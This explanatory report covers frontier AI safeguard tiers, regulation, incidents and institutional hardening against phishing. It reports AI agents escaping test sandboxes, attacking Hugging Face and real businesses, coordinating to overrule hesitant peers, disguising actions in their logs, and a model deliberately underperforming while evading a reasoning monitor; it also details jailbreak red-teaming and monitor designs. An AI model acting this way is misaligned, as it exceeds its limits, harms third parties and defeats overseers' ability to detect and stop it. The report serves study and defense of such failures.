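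AI companies now use the levels as a common scale. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic recommends about SL4 for the industry's most dangerous models.

Nobody has reached SL5. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's view that the level is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic has since started what it calls moonshot projects to find unconventional protection against the best-resourced attackers. An outside group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working out what the level would require. Until such work succeeds, a company that believes its model needs SL5 must either withhold the model or accept a risk it has already called too high.

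These levels cover only theft. A company could reach SL5 and still sell model access to a criminal, so its tiers also have to cover what customers can do with the model.

### What the companies' tiers require

The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways to decide when stricter safeguards should start. Computing power is easy to measure but doesn't reliably indicate danger, and the risk itself is hard to estimate. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to enter a tier of safeguards. For cyberattacks, most frameworks include some version of two thresholds, one for models that greatly help people with little expertise and another for models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves.

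| Company and tier | What triggers it | What the company requires or plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model makes an existing danger much worse, such as by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected networks | Secure development, and tested safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them |
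| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | The company's existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | The model can replace scarce experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses, and advice to governments |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model replaces the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Records of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |
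| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift 1 | The model adds severe expected harm by helping with high-impact attacks | About SL2 for the weights, and a safety case before general release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company considers two routes to such harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model, and plans separate safeguards for each. It might stop a malicious user by training the model to refuse, by monitoring accounts, or by giving access only to people it trusts. It might guard against a misaligned model by adding human oversight or by removing the model's access to the tools it would need to cause harm.

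Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter as written. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level had stricter requirements than the last. For ASL-3, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse (Anthropic, 2026): access controls, filters that run while the model answers, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy led it to build better filters.

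Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it had to meet the higher levels. Its main reason was that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For a model that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop a new biological weapon, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded teams could not reliably get around, and security of about SL4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed mainly for attackers with modest resources.

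thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that safeguards it could easily meet would have defeated the purpose of the higher levels, and that a promise it could not keep alone was no better. It has kept some conditional promises. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

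OpenAI has a similar clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Each of these clauses is reasonable for one company, but together they mean that a model's safeguards depend partly on what competitors do, which does not change how dangerous the model is.

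### OpenAI's Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its Critical tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough for that tier. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

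Another pause overlapped with this one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

The new controls are layered. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that breaking into one program would not by itself give a model access to the internet. Simple detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These requirements also rise with capability.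 OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and for Astra whenever it uses tools at all.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so the company built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account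 complete control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, twenty-seven days after the first warning. It had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks and had added filters and account monitoring. It initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to customers' use of tools.

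Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still describing the update as future work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the company for not working out its response to Critical models and not committing to any particular level of assurance. In the company's favor, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical when it allowed some work to continue, and it imposed new controls quickly. But without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether those controls were good enough. The company itself measured the danger, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leaders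 decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The tier did affect OpenAI's decisions. The company delayed valuable training and accepted a large computing bill, which it might not have done for a model in a lower tier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, and that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of use.

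### What the law requires

Companies wrote the first tiers as voluntary promises. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then borrowed from them but differed on what to enforce.

| Rule | Safeguards or disclosure? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Both | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly disclosure, but developers must follow what they publish | The state attorney general |
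| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure | A new state office, with penalties through the attorney general |
| US government access before release | Early access for testing, with no published list of safeguards | Federal agencies |

The EU's code comes closest to requiring defense in depth. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must define tiers by capability, use safeguards throughout a model's life, and say which attackers their security should stop. The required security measures range from vetting staff to encrypting weights, so a company could hardly comply with one safeguard, although the code does not set a number of layers. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of such a model to reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft. The AI Office gained the power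 to enforce these requirements in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law leaves the framework's content mostly to the developer, so a developer with weak tiers can comply by publishing and following them. But a developer that ignores its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes some promises enforceable, though not always the best-known ones. Anthropic, for example, covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, which it can word more cautiously than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

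New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, which may give the state more expertise than it would have if it relied mainly on prosecutors.

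The federal arrangement is the hardest to describe. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said this was not a license. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes that release as a preview for a small group of trusted partners, which OpenAI coordinated with the government before a wider release.

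The government can therefore delay a model in practice, which neither state law clearly allows. But developers cannot look up which safeguards would satisfy officials, and the public cannot tell whether officials looked for several independent layers of protection or one good filter. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

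### Tiers for a danger nobody can measure well

All of these tiers depend on measuring what a model can do, and the case for defense in depth starts from the difficulty of doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but it refused to answer many of the questions. If each refusal counts as a correct answer, its score rises to 90 percent, which is above the warning level.

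More thorough testing may not show in time how dangerous a model is. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is different from growing a virus. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

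A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor had detected nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it deliberately does badly on real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

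Supporters of tiers can reply that a company does not need to know that a model is dangerous before it acts. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $500 million of harm on average, and a stricter tier would prevent 80 percent of that harm at a cost of $50 million. If *p* is the probability that this model is dangerous, the stricter tier prevents an average of *p* × 0.8 × $500 million, or *p* × $400 million, of harm. That is more than the tier costs whenever *p* is above 12.5 percent, so a company that waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would act much too late.

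Both companies already work partly this way. OpenAI put Astra under stricter controls when it could not rule out that the model belonged in the Critical tier, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution after the model passed the warning marks on three of four tests. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and found its judgments more subjective than it would like. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

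Another option is to set the threshold below the point of danger. The EU's code requires such a safety margin, which must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for improvements made after testing. Google DeepMind similarly sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. But it is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer big enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of its models. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A margin also offers little protection against a model that deliberately does badly on tests, because nobody knows how far its score is from its real ability.

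A precautionary trigger also has drawbacks. If a company can never rule out danger in its newest models, they all go in the top tier, and the tiers no longer help it decide where to spend money. That may still be safer than the alternative, but smaller developers would find it hard to afford, and customers would face more false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

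Companies can rely less on capability tests by tying safeguards to triggers that are easier to observe. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the amount of training compute and then comparing the model with an earlier one. Companies can also base safeguards on what a model has access to. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet be confident that the models are aligned.

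## How have layered AI safeguards performed?

Tiers specify when a company must add safeguards, but they don't show whether the safeguards work. Most published tests cover customers who want a model's help with something dangerous. But the most serious failures of 2026 happened during the companies' own testing, with no customer involved.

### Safeguards against misuse

Suppose a customer wants help growing a dangerous virus. The model's training should make it refuse. If the customer finds a wording that the model would answer, a filter on requests may still block it. A second filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Later, a slower check across all the customer's conversations may reveal a pattern that no single message showed, and the company can ban the account.

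These layers have different weaknesses. Refusal training adds little to the cost of running a model but often fails when someone rephrases a request. The filter on answers depends less on the phrasing of the request because it checks the output for dangerous content. Account monitoring comes too late to stop the first answer, but it is the layer most likely to catch someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps. Attackers have an easier job when they can work on one filter at a time than when they must beat all of them at once.

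Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. The company then paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later design that runs a low-compute check on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which evaluates the question and answer together.

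| System | Effort by testers | Breaches | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, published in 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Far too many harmless requests refused |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
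| Later design, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05 percent of requests refused |

The prototype was hard to break partly because it refused so many requests. The version in the public demonstration was far more usable, but people broke it within a week. Its filters would have caused about 3,800 extra refusals per million ordinary requests, compared with about 500 for the 2026 design. That is a large improvement if the newer filters are at least as strong. The results suggest they are but do not prove it, because the testers and the rules differed.

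A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also doesn't rule out a method that gets a good answer to one question in eight, and one answer may be all that a particular attacker needs. The testers were after prize money, so they had less reason to persist than a government weapons program would.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. That much expert work would put off many amateurs, though not a well-funded group.

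Concern about weak safeguards can also force a company to withdraw a product, as happened with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. According to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* (2026), a monthly roundup from the accountancy body, the newly released Claude Fable 5 had possible weaknesses that could let users get around its controls and use it in a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with White House officials. Companies were using the other model, Mythos, to strengthen their own security, so the withdrawal also took a tool away from defenders.

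Account monitoring is limited for many business customers because their contracts provide that the AI company keeps no record of their requests, so it cannot look back over them for patterns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that OpenAI's existing safeguards for these customers check each request separately. A new system analyzes related requests together, on storage that the customer controls, and sends OpenAI only a short signal about the type of misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring.

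None of these figures measures how much harm the safeguards have prevented. When a filter blocks a request, the company can't see whether the person gave up, downloaded an open model instead, or never had the skill to do damage. The drawbacks of these layers are also much easier to see than the benefits, because wrongly refused customers complain, while the people a safeguard has protected don't know that it did anything.

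### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to break in and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks so that it could measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes that were supposed to cut each agent off from the internet and from the other agents.

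The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The scoring was simpler than they believed, and many already had an answer that would have passed.

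Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19 they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The test lacked two groups of safeguards that OpenAI already had. One was the set it uses for customers' agents, which includes instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's standard instructions and software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. It also reports that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. Both results come from experiments done after the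 incident, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

The other missing safeguard was monitoring of the models' reasoning. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and another model can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI was already doing this for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for these tests. Filters that block hacking would distort the scores on a hacking test, so there is good reason to remove them, but a monitor that only reads the reasoning would not have changed the scores.

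Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also did not act on warnings in time. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. The people in charge of the repair did not know how important the message board was, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

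The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. So the June alert shows that the detector worked but the response failed. More detectors would not have helped much if staff had kept treating the results as a routine side effect of testing hackers.

The models' own training gave some protection, but not enough. A few agents refused to take part, and one noted that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others had doubts but were talked out of them. One agent paused because it thought the attack went beyond its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", as if someone with authority had approved. The agents' restraint was therefore far from independent of what other agents did. Those that refused could not stop the rest, and the 700 willing agents were more than enough to carry out the attack.

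### The replay and the September failure

After the incident, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of reasoning to tests of this kind, even though this takes about 20 percent more computing power. The company also set rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI tested whether the new monitoring would have helped by running it on the agents' recorded behavior. The system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them. The technology news site Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

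A replay is also an easier test than a live event. OpenAI had spent weeks studying this incident and had used what it learned to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behavior. Agents in a recording cannot change their plans in response to being monitored. The replay also tests only whether the monitors raise an alert, not whether the run then stops, and in June the run continued after an alert.

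On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got out of an environment that should have had no internet connection and sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm seems to have been small, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first such escape the company had reported since announcing its new security measures in August. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls.

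This time the monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. But the automatic system that should have ended the run failed, and the model kept going for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

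Isolation and automatic shutdown had both failed, but monitoring and people had made up for them, which is how defense in depth is supposed to work. It worked partly because the model was doing little damage. In July, an alarm delayed by two and a half hours would still have come more than a day before the breach, but it would have been too late against agents that needed only an hour.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a replacement for the part that had failed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. Control Room does not depend on the individual job's code, which researchers change often. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs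 stop rather than continue without it.

A person or a program still has to give the order. False alarms are common enough that OpenAI does not let every alert wake its staff. As of late October, only alerts from the training of its most advanced models could wake them. Alerts from most other work waited for office hours, and those from employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, were switched off. The September 20 alert came on a Sunday and got a quick response because it was from a training run. The same alert from a routine test might have waited until Monday. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

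### OpenAI's four layers

On November 18, OpenAI described its protections as defense in depth with four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The table shows the state of each layer during the July tests and the changes OpenAI has made or begun since.

| Layer | During the July tests | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating | Rewards for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and training to distrust unauthorized instructions |
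| Sandboxing | In place, and the agents defeated it | Separate barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster, and no live internet during frontier training |
| Blocking safeguards | Switched off to measure full ability | Case-by-case approval to restart work, with conditions on instructions and review |
| Monitoring | Security alerts only, with nobody reading the models' reasoning | Monitoring of reasoning and actions, with rules for pausing work |

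OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training. But once employees start using a model for real work, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. A sandbox strict enough to be safe would then make the model useless, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and the blocking safeguards.

OpenAI also tests the barriers by having its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that these attacks found new weaknesses. This is probably the most convincing test available to the company, because the attackers have the same abilities as the models it needs to contain. But OpenAI has to repeat the test with each new model, since a barrier that holds against one may not hold against the next.

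The monitoring layer is a series of checks that get progressively slower and more expensive. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a second model sits between the simple detectors and the automated investigators and reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. For sensitive work, a last check compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs.

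That last check matters because an agent may try to falsify its own record. METR's team found that agents in the July incident had researched how to do this extensively, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale actions that the agent had successfully disguised. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard for outsiders to reconcile fully. Either way, network logs are safer evidence than a transcript because the agent does not write them.

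Alignment training can also weaken monitoring. If a company lowers a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI has seen this happen, so when a monitor that reads this reasoning flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. If it penalized or dropped flagged samples, training would teach the model to get past the monitor, and the two layers would no longer be independent. This policy leaves some bad behavior unpunished by that route, so the company has to discourage it in other ways.

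### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and then broken into the systems of three organizations. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* describes two of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with the same name as a fictional company in the test and reached its production database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded it during the roughly one hour it was available.

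Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which rarely gave up, it tried to quit eight times, but the test lacked a working exit, which would have been a very easy safeguard to add. It then attacked a stranger's computer that it mistook for part of the exercise.

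These models had been told that their test environments were not connected to the internet, but the environments had been misconfigured and were connected, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. All four tests came from the same outside company, Irregular, so its setup may be a common cause. Otherwise, the incidents resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, assumed that the isolation would hold, and learned what had happened only when it reviewed the records. In the January case, it found out more than six months later.

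Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company has since built a detector that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access in real time, and can block the action and alert a person. Outside testers must now use sealed sandboxes, try to break them before testing and monitor the models throughout. Anthropic resumed external hacking tests after about a month.

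Meta has disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why several companies independently made the same mistake. They all seem to have assumed that a model inside a sandbox needed little watching.

### Who checks the companies' figures

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies whose safeguards failed. The companies deserve some credit for publishing so much embarrassing information, and Anthropic might never have found its incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. But a company chooses what to look for and can report only what it finds. Kahn writes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more cases in which its agents acted without authorization, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Transluce, an independent research group,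 said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to this claim when Kahn's article appeared.

METR's investigation is the best outside evidence on the July incident. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and read or sampled about 1,300 transcripts, with AI agents doing much of the analysis. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the report notes every important removal. The team also admits considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's fixes, so it supports the account of what the agents did but not the claim that the problem is under control.

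METR and Redwood Research separately tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before OpenAI expanded it, and found gaps. OpenAI says it has closed most of them. Nobody has published a comparable outside test of the expanded system.

The most useful figure would be the monitors' miss rate, but OpenAI's October account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI. The company does collect some of the data needed to estimate a miss rate. Where it uses the simple detectors, it also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they did not flag to later checks. If those checks found three real problems in that sample, the detectors would probably have missed about 60 in all, because the sample is a twentieth of the unflagged activity. The true number would be higher if the later checks also missed some. They might, because the reviewer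 is another OpenAI model and could have the same blind spots as the model it reviews.

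## How can key institutions be hardened against hacking and phishing?

The safeguards that AI companies run don't affect attackers who use a downloaded model or no AI at all, so hospitals, banks and water utilities need their own defenses. Making these institutions harder to break into and quicker to recover, known as hardening, is the standard example of a measure that helps even when no one can forecast the threat. A login system that rejects stolen passwords protects against criminals, foreign spies and AI agents alike. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much as human intruders would have, so many of the usual defenses apply to AI agents too.

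Hardening can make most attacks on a hospital harder to carry out and limit the damage from those that succeed. A hospital can't expect to keep out the best state hackers when AI companies can't yet do so, and hardening does nothing about an engineered biological virus.

### Which institutions come first

The US government has a list of 55 "National Critical Functions", such as supplying water and distributing electricity. Ee and colleagues quote the official definition, which covers functions so vital that their disruption would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the list to decide which risks matter most. When CISA released the list, the homeland security news site HSToday explained that earlier programs had concentrated on particular assets and organizations. Focusing on functions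 shows dependencies more clearly, because a city could lose its water through an attack on the utility, the power company, or the firm that maintains the pumps' software.

Ee and colleagues want CISA or a research institution to study the functions most exposed to AI, starting with no more than ten. A function may be exposed because the organizations behind it rely on AI that could fail or be attacked, or because attackers could use AI against it. The study would follow the model of RAND's work on climate change, which assessed 27 functions for 2030, 2050 and 2100. RAND found that water supply and public safety were at greatest risk, and that electricity distribution was most likely to spread a failure to other functions. AI changes too fast for such distant dates, so Ee and colleagues suggest looking five to ten years ahead and revising the study every year or two.

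Deciding which institutions to harden first requires some of the forecasting that hardening was supposed to avoid. A hospital can buy login keys without a forecast, but a government with a limited budget needs at least a rough one to choose between hospitals and power companies. In an early attempt at this, US federal agencies had to assess the risks from AI to each infrastructure sector by January 2024. According to GAO, the US government's auditor, all of them submitted assessments, but none fully carried out the six activities that a sound assessment needs.

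### One email to a hospital

Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from a hospital. It has an AI model search the hospital's website and the public profiles of its staff for a clerk who pays suppliers. The model writes her an email that seems to come from her supervisor, names a real supplier, and asks her to check a disputed invoice before noon. A link in the email leads to a copy of the hospital's login page. This is phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a password, a payment or a click. Phishing tailored to one person is called spear phishing.

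The mail filter is the first defense against a phishing email. It checks the sender, the links and the wording, and whether other people have reported the same message. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that filters at a large public university caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days. Another 934, about 5 percent of the total, got through and led to incidents. The true share that got through was probably higher, because nobody could count the emails that went unnoticed.

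AI weakens this layer in some ways and strengthens it in others. A model can write a new email for each target, so lists of previously reported messages are little help, and *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) warns that rephrasing by a language model makes older detection methods less effective. But models can also detect phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, a filter that wrongly blocked 15 percent of legitimate mail, too much for any hospital to use, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

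Suppose the email gets through and the clerk types her password into the fake page. If the hospital also requires a code from a text message, the page can collect that too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Adaptive Security's *Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2026), a security company's guide, explains that such a relay can then copy the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in.

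A security key blocks this attack. The key is a small device, or a chip inside a phone or laptop, that works only with the web address where the clerk registered it. The fake page has a different address, so the gang gets nothing it can use to log in, even if the email fools her completely. More convincing AI-written emails therefore do not weaken this layer.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reports that attackers who targeted more than 130 companies texted its staff a link to a fake login page. The attackers obtained working passwords but could not get past the security keys. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, so it had reason to publicize the story, but the outcome is what one would expect from the keys' design.

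Keys don't stop every attack. If the clerk opens a malicious attachment, the malware runs on a computer where she has already logged in. The gang could also call the IT desk, imitate her voice and ask for a replacement key. So the hospital limits what each account can do. The clerk's account can open invoices but not patient records, and it can't install software on other machines.

The hospital also separates its networks, so that billing office computers have no direct connection to the scanners, the infusion pumps or the backup system. The separation is rarely complete, because the billing office needs to know which treatments patients received. An intruder could use any connection that remains, so someone has to monitor each one.

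The gang might want only a payment. Its email would then ask the clerk to change the supplier's bank details, which requires no stolen password or malicious software. The defense is a call-back check, in which the clerk phones the supplier before changing the details, using the number in the original contract and never the one in the email. The gang can use an AI voice to make a convincing call to the clerk, but intercepting her call to a number the hospital already had is much harder. Banks can do the same check before making an unusual transfer. Fraud of this kind, known as business email compromise, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI.

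If every other defense fails, the gang encrypts the hospital's files and demands money to unlock them. It will try to encrypt the backups too, so the hospital needs at least one offline copy that an intruder on the network can't reach. That copy lets the hospital restore its records without paying, but it doesn't stop the gang from publishing the patient data it has stolen.

Staff also need to rehearse recovering from an attack. A hospital that has never tried to restore its backups may find out during an attack that one database is missing or that restoration takes three weeks. In a rehearsal, doctors work from paper charts for a few hours while technicians rebuild the most urgent systems. A recovery plan is useless if it is stored only on a server that the attackers have encrypted, as is a phone list that exists only in the email system.

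### Emails written by people and by AI

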